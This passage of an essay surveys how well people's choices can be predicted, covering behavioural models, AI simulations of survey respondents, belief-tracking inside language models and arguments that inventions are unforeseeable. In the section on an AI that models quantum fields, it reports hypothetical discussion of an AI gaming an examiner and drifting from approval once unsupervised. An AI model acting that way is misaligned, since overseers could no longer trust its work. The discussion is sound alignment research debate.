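Better evidence comes from experiments in which Centaur made every choice itself, without human choices to continue from. In a task where people learn which of two options gives more points, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In the spaceship task, some people plan using their knowledge of where each ship goes, while others tend to repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduced both kinds of behavior and mixtures of the two.

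Even so, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the spaceship task has no right answers, because psychologists designed it to identify how people learn. A model could match the range of human choices and still arrive at them differently. A Science news story (2025) about the criticisms described clear differences, such as Centaur's ability to recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times.

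*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and the same method would probably work on any data with regular patterns, human or not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted human choices in economic games 64 per cent of the time but an artificial agent's choices only 35 per cent of the time, much like the people in the original study. More training on artificial agents might well remove this difference, so the result doesn't answer the objection.

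Someone who only wants forecasts does not need a mechanism. The possible shortcut is a more practical concern, because habits no longer predict behavior well when people have a reason to change them. Researchers could test for it by asking one group to win as many points as possible and another to win as few as possible, and having Centaur predict the first choices each group makes after some unpaid practice. A model that follows the task should predict that the groups will diverge before it has been given any data in which they do.

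### Simulating particular people

A model can correctly predict what most people will do and still be of little use for predicting what one of them will do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. For each person, the researchers gave a language model this information, except the answers being tested, and told it to answer as that person would.

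The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most simulations. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model given age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
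| Language model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Statistical model trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Language model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model given the same information and trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same people answering again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulating a person from facts such as age, race and politics was hardly better than simulating them with no personal information. A simulation based on these facts agreed with the actual person 61 per cent of the time, and with a simulation given no personal information 75 per cent of the time. Adding the person's interview and survey answers raised agreement with the person to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64 per cent.

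The statistical model did just as well as the best simulation with Claude. It was a set of decision trees that could learn connections between people's answers, for instance that people who give one answer about religion tend to give another about marriage. Unlike Claude, it needed other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, so it couldn't be used for a question that nobody had asked before.

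Claude could sometimes infer an answer from something else a participant had said. For example, if she said she was studying full-time, she probably had no supervisor at work. Participants directly stated the answers to about one question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. The simulations still matched 67.1 per cent of answers after the researchers randomly removed four fifths of each interview, so most of the useful information didn't take two hours to collect.

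Early reports of this work made the simulations sound more impressive. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the simulations matched participants' answers 85 per cent as often as participants matched their own when asked twice. By the figures in the table, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent on the same measure.

The simulations failed to predict what people did with money in games where they had to decide how much to share or whether to trust a stranger. Even with the interview and the survey answers, Claude's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated participants stayed too close to the choice that would earn them the most. Training the smaller model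 on other people's choices reduced its error to 0.24, but it then predicted the same choice for nearly everyone and overestimated their generosity.

Treating people as rational isn't necessarily to blame for this, because Dennett's method requires the predictor to find out what people want, and many people want to be fair as well as to make money. The interviews apparently didn't reveal how much money each person would give up to be fair. The simulations also exaggerated how strongly people would react in the experiments. The typical effect was 4.9 times as large as in the real participants, although the simulations were good at predicting which effects would be larger than others.

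*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* compares how well a specially trained language model and a statistical model based on demographic facts predict the answers of groups rather than individuals. The language model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the statistical model 76.8 per cent. The gap was smaller for the exact distribution of answers to questions kept out of the training data. Correcting the language model's prediction would mean moving about 4.5 per cent of respondents to a different answer, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model.

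Those questions came from families of surveys that the model had trained on. On questions that were new to it, its error was 4.7 per cent, higher than that of two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 (3.7 per cent) and Opus 5.5 (3.3 per cent). As with the gambles, special training helped most where the new cases resembled those used in training.

### The course of a life

Every test described so far has involved answers people gave or choices they made within a few weeks of the information used to predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams made forecasts years ahead. The teams received detailed data from a study that had followed American children since birth, and had to predict six outcomes for the children, their parents and their households, such as the child's school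 grades and whether the family would be evicted.

Many of the teams used machine learning, but even the best predictions were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and much less on the method. Because so many methods went wrong about the same families, a better method is unlikely to help much. Whatever made those families turn out differently was probably missing from the data or hadn't happened yet when the data were collected.

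The teams didn't have today's language models or two-hour interviews with the families, so newer methods might do somewhat better. The challenge also didn't test what someone who knew the parents well could have predicted from their hopes and plans. But such a person would have faced much the same limit. A mother who is determined to keep her home and has a sensible plan for paying the rent may still lose the home because her employer closes four years later. Even Maria's closest colleague, asked the day before where she would be at half past five, would have wrongly said the station, because the tree had not yet fallen.

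## Whether an AI that predicts the world needs the concept of an agent

Maia's accuracy at chess does not show whether it represents what players are trying to do. The same question arises for an AI that learns to predict the whole world, including people. Such an AI might need an agency concept, a part of its model that represents something as having goals and information and acting on them.

### A model of every molecule

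In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, imagines a model that has no concept of an agent. It simulates every molecule in some human beings, so it would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values. In one sense the model has therefore learned human values, since it contains them in the same way the people do. But it consists entirely of facts about molecules, and none of them is labeled as something a person wants.

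A model can contain information that its user can't yet use. Anyone who knows the number 8,051 has enough information to work out its prime factors, but can't use them until they find that they are 83 and 97. Similarly, someone with the molecule model has all the information about what Maria wants, but to use it they would need a rule for working out her goals from the positions of her molecules. Wentworth argues that finding this rule is the hard part, and that making the model predict better doesn't help. He says the same of trees, since a model of every molecule in a forest contains the trees without indicating where one ends and the next begins.

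Nozick's Martians had this problem with the broker's order. The problem doesn't affect their forecasts, but it would matter to anyone giving the model an instruction such as "help Maria get what she wants", because the instruction refers to something the model doesn't identify.

A model's representation of something is more usable when the rule for finding it is shorter. For the molecule model, the rule would have to pick out Maria's brain and interpret the activity in it. In a trained neural network, the rule might be as short as "multiply these numbers by these weights and add the results".

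### Why limited predictors summarise

Such short rules exist for trees. Wentworth points out that in many networks trained for prediction, a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees. This happens in networks with different designs and training data, so he looks for the explanation in the properties of trees.

His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps whatever matters for predicting things far away. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has effects, but the random motion of the air drowns them out before they reach someone across a field. The tree's height and species still make a difference at that distance. A model that tracked every molecule wouldn't need the summary, but no real computer can handle that much information. A limited system that makes good predictions about distant things should therefore use summaries like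 "tree", regardless of who built it.

The argument suggests that a predictor with room for only a few facts about Maria should keep track of her goals. Suppose a member of staff at the nursery wonders at four o'clock whether she will come. Her pulse and the position of her hands on the keyboard will make no difference by half past six, but her wish to collect her daughter will.

Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values. Much of his doubt was about how natural abstractions work, and he allowed that they might be the wrong way to think about the problem. He also warned that nobody knows what form such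 a representation would take, so researchers might not recognise one if they found it.

A concept of agency requires less than a concept of human values. A model could represent Maria as heading for the nursery and knowing about the trains while having only a crude idea of what she cares about. If Wentworth's estimate for values is right, a predictor should be at least as likely to form some concept of agency. But a system can represent people's goals without sharing them. Even if a system had a simple representation of human values, Wentworth gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that further training on what people want would lead it to adopt those values.

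### From gases to people

Wentworth and his colleagues have since tried to turn natural abstraction into a mathematical theory. Wentworth (2025) explains the idea in *The Plan* with a box of gas. Chaotic collisions soon make the individual molecules unpredictable, and the only useful information left is the number of molecules, their total energy and the size of the box. An alien or a superintelligent AI would be left with the same information as a human, because the limit comes from how gases behave.

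The theory centers on the natural latent, a summary of a system that meets two conditions. First, many separate parts of the system each reveal the summary, as almost any small portion of the gas reveals the temperature. Second, once an observer knows the summary, one part provides no further information about the others. Wentworth reports that such a summary captures all the information that travels from one part to another.

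Maria's goal seems to meet the first condition fairly well. A colleague could infer it from her message to the nursery, from the bus she runs for, or from how often she looks at the clock. The second condition is more doubtful, because her habits and mood also connect one thing she does with the next. People also don't reach equilibrium as a gas does, so there is no similar proof that the effects of everything except their goals fade.

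Wentworth calls natural latents "a major foothold", but he lists large gaps in the theory. It can identify which information a model must pass on, but it explains much less about how to represent that information or about the laws that connect one summary with another. Researchers understand even less about how trained networks come to represent such summaries. So far, the theory gives good reason to expect any intelligent observer of a gas to use something like temperature, but it doesn't establish that every observer of people would use the concept of goals.

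### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects AI systems to have much less in common with us. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggested that their main disagreement was about natural abstraction, and put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about it at about 10 to 20 per cent.

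Yudkowsky replied in a comment that sounded more moderate, as another commenter, Martin Randall, noticed. He expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours when they serve only to predict the natural world, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example was "easy to understand", which depends on the kind of mind doing the understanding. An AI might have nothing corresponding to effort, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven different methods works on them.

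Yudkowsky thinks human values depend heavily on human internals in this way. Wentworth agreed because people care about their own emotions and want some control over their own futures. He contrasted people with a robot that only tries to reduce the amount of blue in the universe, a goal that hardly involves the robot itself.

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied that human behaviour also depends on what happens inside people, so anything that predicts our behaviour well has to take that into account. He thinks people are enough like agents that treating them as pursuing goals is a computationally efficient way to predict them. An efficient model of anything closely connected with human behaviour should therefore represent human values fairly explicitly.

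Another commenter, xpym, objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent both, because people understand themselves in terms of their professed values, and this affects what they do. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

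This is a good reply as far as prediction goes. Whether Maria wants to reach the nursery is a fact about Maria, and a predictor can test its guess against where she goes, whatever its own mind is like. Ebenezer Dukakis made a related point in the same discussion. He thought he could learn what an alien species values and finds easy to understand without using his ability to reflect on himself.

People can be understood without simulating them, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument. An AI that never got tired and had never looked after a child would predict Maria badly if it had to imagine itself in her place. But it could learn from examples that tired people take familiar routes, much as a zoologist can learn what attracts a moth.

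Learning from examples may still produce concepts that match ours only in familiar cases. Bushnaq himself saw little reason to expect an AI's representation of human values to be closely related to the AI's own goals. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI any intended goal, even one it can represent. Wentworth replied that they probably agreed about that, since he didn't expect current methods to do that reliably either.

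### An AI that models quantum fields

A commenter called ozziegooen couldn't see how an AI could be highly capable and still unable to use our concepts. The commenter argued that language models can already discuss people, so a much more intelligent system could surely translate between its own way of thinking and ours.

Wentworth answered with a deliberately extreme example, an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. It would contain detailed simulations of human beings and could predict and interact with people without ever using the concept of a human being. Anyone who wanted it to follow an instruction would have to specify that instruction in terms of quantum fields.

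ozziegooen suggested that the AI could adopt human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist who knows about relativity can still answer a question in ordinary mechanics. Wentworth replied that it would never need them. To hold a conversation, it could simulate what would happen after each sound its speaker might make, and choose the sound that led to the outcome it wanted. To pass an exam, it could predict which marks on the page would cause the examiner to award a high score, without considering what the questions meant. He added that he was playing devil's advocate, and that he mostly agreed with ozziegooen.

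But if the AI can do everything that a system with our concepts could do, it is hard to see why lacking them matters. ozziegooen imagined asking it to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth replied that the AI would pursue its own representation of this goal, and that its concepts of "company" and "accept" might diverge from ours in unfamiliar situations.

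According to the commenter dxu, this could happen once nobody is supervising the AI. While a person is supervising it, the AI can predict whether the next sounds from that person will express approval, and check that prediction against the person's actual response. Without a supervisor, it has to work out what somebody would have approved of, and it would rely on whatever stand-in for approval it had learned. That stand-in might have matched the supervisor's judgements only during training.

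Dukakis doubted that the stand-in would be so fragile. An AI trained to predict text, for example, would constantly have to work out from its quantum fields what a philosopher was about to write, so it would get a lot of practice at finding people's opinions in a physical simulation. dxu accepted that training would reward correct predictions, but not that it would ensure the AI made them by representing the philosopher's opinions.

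The AI could in principle simulate the absent supervisor and see how she reacts. But it would have to decide which physical events count as asking her, and whether she has deliberated or merely given in. The Martians couldn't draw these distinctions from particles alone. dxu's argument therefore identifies a problem for instructing such an AI, though not for its forecasts.

David Jilk thought that in the most extreme version of the problem, an AI that couldn't grasp any of our concepts would be limited in what it could do. It couldn't learn physics from our books and would have to rediscover science through its own slow experiments. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that an utterly alien AI could quickly master human technology. It doesn't rule out the AI Yudkowsky described in 2024, which might share our concept of an electron but divide up human motives in an unfamiliar way.

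### What the cost of physics settles

Wentworth said he didn't expect a strong AI to simulate the world as quantum fields. Simulating even one brain atom by atom is far from feasible, so any AI that predicts people in practice will have to summarise them. A perfect physical predictor with no concept of agency is therefore only a thought experiment.

However, the AI's summary may differ from ours. It could predict what many people will do from their habits, as Centaur may have done with people who kept pressing J, or from what others in the same role usually do. On an ordinary day, it could predict Maria's movements as well from her habits as from her goals, and the habits may take less space to store.

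Goals become more useful for prediction as circumstances vary more, as with the walker whose corridor was blocked. A predictor that must handle many new situations with limited memory therefore benefits more from representing goals than one that handles only familiar situations.

Even then, it might not separate beliefs from desires as we do. Suppose an AI predicts whether people passing a café will go in. Some walk past because they don't want coffee, and others because they don't know the café sells it. The AI could use a single number for how likely each person is to enter, and this would work well until somebody put up a sign advertising coffee. To predict who will respond to the sign, it has to distinguish people who lack the desire from those who lack the information.

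An AI that only forecasts how many passengers will use a railway line may never need to make this distinction. An AI that talks to people, or plans around what they will do when they learn something new, has much more reason to make it. But training may not produce what would be efficient, so researchers have looked inside trained networks.

### Networks that learned from behaviour

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment with ToMnet, a network that learned only from the behaviour of artificial agents moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' name for the ability to attribute mental states to others. One part of ToMnet summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current one, and a third combines these summaries to predict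 what the agent will do next.

When agents moved at random according to fixed preferences, ToMnet's predictions came close to the best possible ones, which Rabinowitz and colleagues could calculate using Bayes' rule. ToMnet also learned to infer the goals of agents that planned routes. The researchers then used agents that saw only part of the grid, while ToMnet saw all of it. ToMnet learned that these agents could act on false beliefs, and it passed a version of the test in which Maxi looks for his chocolate where he left it.

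This shows that a network can learn to predict agents from their goals and information without anyone programming in the assumption that they are rational. It is weaker evidence that a general predictor would do so, because Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet only on agents and designed it with separate parts for an agent's lasting character and its current state of mind.

A later chess experiment used a more general kind of network. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on the written moves of 16 million games from Lichess. He trained it only to predict the next character of the text, without giving it the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

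Karvonen tested what the model had learned with linear probes, simple programs that estimate a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal activity. One probe identified what was on each square of the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Another distinguished players with the white pieces rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The skill probe was right 69.3 per cent of the time on an untrained network of the same size, because even random processing preserves some information about the moves, so only the accuracy above that level came from what the model had learned.

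A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the model's internal activity. He chose a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the model's internal representation of the board, leaving the written moves unchanged. The model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 41 per cent when he didn't change its activity.

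He did something similar with skill. He averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played Stockfish at its weakest setting. When games began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Subtracting the difference instead lowered it to 5.9 per cent. In normal games, adding the difference helped only slightly, raising the win rate from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent.

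Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model predicts the kind of game bad players would play, and that the adjustment makes it predict a better game. In either case, the model had learned to estimate a hidden trait of the players because this helped it predict their moves. Skill isn't a goal or a belief, though, and chess gives a predictor little reason to represent differences in either.

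### Beliefs in language models

Keeping track of what each character knows is more useful when predicting stories. In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk. A colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, stories like this, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained probes to tell whether the statement was true and whether the main character believed it.

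The probes read the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Probes on many heads could identify whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not identify what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80 per cent accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that processes video as well as text.

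Zhu and colleagues then tested whether this activity affected the model's answers. Without intervention, Mistral answered correctly in only 33 per cent of the stories where a character had a false belief, which is worse than guessing between the two options. When the researchers pushed its activity in the direction that represented "the character believes this, but it isn't true", its accuracy rose to 66 per cent. Pushing in random directions had no effect. Accuracy on stories with true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. But the share of stories in which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 per cent, so the change didn't simply make it answer as if every character was mistaken.

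That may be mostly what happened in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories in which it got both versions right hardly changed, from 37 to 38 per cent.

The direction that Zhu and colleagues found also helped Mistral predict what a character would do, raising its accuracy on the false-belief versions of these questions from 30 to 40 per cent. The gain is modest, but it matters to whether the model has a concept of an agent, because it connects what a character believes with how she acts.

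*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, works out the answer. The study used stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee".

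Prakash and colleagues found that the model does this in stages. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story, and stores the marks for the character and container together with the drink. When the question arrives, it uses the marks for "Carla" and "cup" to identify the drink as the second one, and then retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this, they ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the model's activity at the end of that prompt into the same place in the original prompt. When they copied it from the late layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then it had already fetched the word. When they copied it from earlier layers, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink", which was beer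 in the original story.

The model used a similar method when the story stated that one character could see what the other was doing. Changing the model's activity as if Bob could see Carla changed its answer from "unknown" to the name of Carla's drink. These experiments used very simple stories, and only ones the model answered correctly. But they show that in these cases the model combined information about who had done what and who could see whom, rather than just repeating the most likely drink.

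### Beliefs, photographs and code

These mechanisms could be a general way of keeping track of information. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* by comparing beliefs with other things that can go out of date. If someone moves a book while Alice looks away, she still believes it is in the old place. A photograph taken before the move also shows the book in the old place, but a photograph has no mind. The third case is code in the programming language Python, where "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, whereas "b = a" gives the same list a second name.

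The researchers replaced the output of each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time, to see which heads affected the model's answers. Heads in the middle layers responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the current situation, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The middle-layer heads that affected answers about beliefs were largely the same ones that affected answers about code (the effects had a correlation of 0.90) and photographs (0.76).

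Sahin and colleagues then measured how the middle heads' activity differed between cases that were out of date and cases that weren't, and added this difference to the heads' activity on stories about beliefs. A difference taken from belief stories shifted the model's output towards the alternative answer by 20.9 units on its internal scale for comparing two answers. A difference from photographs shifted it by 23.2 units, and one from code by 15.6. Shuffling the changes among the heads had almost no effect. The signal transferred less well in other directions. On code, a difference from belief stories had only 36 per cent of the effect of a difference from code itself.

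In people, a region towards the back of the brain responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Qwen seems to rely more on a general method for noticing that a record is out of date, although Sahin and colleagues say it may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

The result also suggests that the researchers in the earlier Mistral experiment may instead have been strengthening a general signal of mismatch. Pushing the model's activity towards "the character believes this" worked only when the direction also meant the statement was false.

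A model that uses general machinery may still have a concept of an agent, since people also use ordinary memory to keep track of each other's beliefs. But that concept has to connect information with a goal and an action. Representing information that can be wrong is not enough, because a photograph can also be wrong and nobody expects it to act. Most of these experiments tested only the information. The best evidence here that a model connects all three comes from ToMnet, which learned from artificial agents in very simple surroundings.

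Language models learn from text that already describes people in terms of what they think and want, another advantage that an AI learning purely from physical data would lack. A model may therefore represent beliefs because we write about them, so its representations are weaker evidence that any predictor of the world would develop the concept without such text. Karvonen's model and ToMnet had no such descriptions to learn from, so their results are more relevant to that question, even though they are simpler.

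### Altered stories

A model with a general understanding of beliefs should still pass a familiar test when its details change. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests at the level of nine-year-old children. In one test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label, and the model has to predict what she believes is in the bag. GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's best models, correctly answered "chocolate".

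Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered a test in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the model predicts what she believes is inside. When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. The probability was 98 per cent when Sam couldn't read, 97 per cent when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

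Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but can't work out 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers without learning to multiply.

Newer models do much better, but tests published in 2026 still found mistakes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so models couldn't have seen them in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all work through a problem in writing before answering. The models got most of the altered label stories right, as well as the stories in which one character tells another he is going to move something.

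All four models failed when an object was in plain sight on top of a container. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower, but Claude answered that he would look for it on the chest and called the story a "classic false belief task". When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the other three got none. On the ten remaining questions, Claude got full marks when it could reason first and seven out of ten when it couldn't.

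de Haan and colleagues think these two changes are hard because noticing them requires picturing the scene. Claude's remark also suggests that it recognised a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer. Either way, a model could keep good track of what Adu has been told and still fail to realise what he can see. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that traced many errors on Ullman's stories to weak models of the world rather than to a failure to represent beliefs.

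There were only two questions for each kind of change, and companies have released more capable models since GPT-5. The results therefore show that some leading models of 2025 still made these mistakes, but not that the best models of late 2026 do.

Other evidence suggests that models' grasp of beliefs has been uneven. Sahin and colleagues cite a study that searched for stories that models would find difficult, by varying who entered, left, spoke and moved things. GPT-4o was right about these stories 9 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Sahin and colleagues add that adults also sometimes fail altered versions of the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of what other people believe improve with model size, but shift when researchers change the wording in ways that shouldn't matter. The models' representations of what is true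 are more stable.

A model may represent someone's state of mind without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it. Using someone's beliefs in a plan is therefore a harder test. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could choose actions that would lead someone to hold a particular belief. On the tasks involving false beliefs, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, never succeeded. People succeeded about 55 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48 per cent and GPT-5 about 80 per cent.

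## Whether human inventions can be forecast

Maria's colleague can predict that she will catch a bus without having to think of anything new, because buses already exist. To predict that she will invent a particular way of getting to the nursery, he would have to describe something nobody had thought of yet. Karl Popper, Alasdair MacIntyre and David Deutsch have each argued that nobody can do this, and that much of history is unpredictable as a result. If they are right, knowing what people want and believe does not help us predict some of the most important things they do.

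### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), his book against Marxism and other theories based on supposed laws of historical development. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* lists its five steps. Human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. It follows that nobody can predict the future course of history, that there can be no science of history like theoretical physics, and that looking for one is a mistake.

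Thomas Malthus wrongly predicted that the population would soon outgrow its food supply. McDonough (2021) points out in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that Malthus relied on the best knowledge of his day but couldn't allow for what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. McDonough adds that Marx may have spoiled his own forecast by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. Maria also makes a prediction fail when she hears that she will take the bus and calls a taxi instead.

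The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper defended briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell his students that they don't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that his exam contained any such questions.

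That is a fair criticism of the short defence, which Popper said wasn't a proof. His longer argument concerns a predictor, a person or a machine, that tries to work out its own future results. To learn what it will conclude next week, it has to go through the reasoning that leads there, and by the time it finishes it has reached the conclusion rather than predicted it. Popper thought the same was true of a society of predictors. His argument sets a limit on what a predictor can know about itself, as does Wolpert's theorem about devices that predict the world they belong to.

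Popper's argument doesn't stop one person from forecasting another's discoveries. A physics teacher can predict what her pupils will find out in tomorrow's experiment because she already knows it. Similarly, Nozick's Martians could have worked out every ink mark on Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent before he applied for it, and any Martian who could read the marks would have had his design before he did. The argument therefore applies to people forecasting the discoveries of their own society, where nobody has the answer yet.

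He still allowed for many other predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. He said his argument ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge might affect the result.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it.

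Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre, who calls the idea of predicting some inventions "conceptually incoherent". He argues that if an invention consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, anyone who predicts it must already have worked out that concept.

The wheel suits this argument unusually well, because a description of a wheel is almost a set of instructions for making one. With most inventions, people can have the concept before they can make it work. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about four centuries before anyone flew an aeroplane, and some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

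In a speech, Bill Gates predicted advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. Ballor notes that these forecasts also combined ideas people already had, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to them. Ballor concludes that we can expect radical inventions to keep appearing, but can't know what they will be.

New concepts are only one source of unpredictability that MacIntyre describes. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a university outline of the book, lists three others: people can't be sure of their own future decisions, they often have to act on incomplete information about each other, and accidents happen. All of these affect inventors, who change their minds, hide their work from rivals and sometimes discover things by accident. MacIntyre also warns that a discovery can be explainable afterwards even if no one could have predicted it. But he thinks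 much of social life is predictable, including what people have scheduled and what they regularly do in large numbers.

### Nuclear power in 1900

Deutsch makes the most sweeping version of the argument, that the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle. In *Against Bayesianism*, when the podcaster Joe Walker asked him why, he gave the example of someone in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could be a source of power. Deutsch says nobody could have predicted the discovery of nuclear energy, because that would have required knowing about it already.

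He then supposes that someone magically told the forecaster that nuclear energy was coming. The forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil after about 1950, and that there would be no global warming. That forecast would have been wrong, partly because environmentalists turned against nuclear power, which nobody in 1900 could have foreseen either.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions from present knowledge, from prophecy, which tries to go further. According to a review of the book in Times Higher Education, prophecy rests on an inability to imagine future knowledge. Deutsch also makes a stronger claim, quoted on the blog noah's notes, that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. People in 1900, for example, hadn't thought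 of nuclear power, so they had no view of how likely it was.

The date matters a great deal in this example. In the early 1900s, physicists found that radioactive elements give off enormous energy over their lifetimes, and some wondered whether anyone could release it faster. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns how to do this in 1933, and nations later fight with atomic bombs. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". That same month, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made both reactors and bombs possible.

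Wells was partly lucky, and Szilard had read the novel, so the forecast may have helped bring about what it predicted. Wells also got the physics of the bombs wrong, since his bombs explode for weeks. But he identified the problem, expected someone to solve it and foresaw one of the main uses of the solution, without knowing about chain reactions. Deutsch is right that a forecaster in 1900 would have missed nuclear power, but by 1914 one who followed physics could have given it a reasonable probability.

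Deutsch also told Walker that we can't know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. Taken strictly, this would rule out predicting where Maria will be at half past five, because somebody might invent teleportation at five. We can ignore that possibility because we know something about how long inventions take to come into everyday use.

### Forecasting the problem instead of the answer

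A forecaster who can't say what a new idea will be may still be able to predict who will work on a problem, whether they will solve it, and roughly when, because these predictions don't require having the idea.

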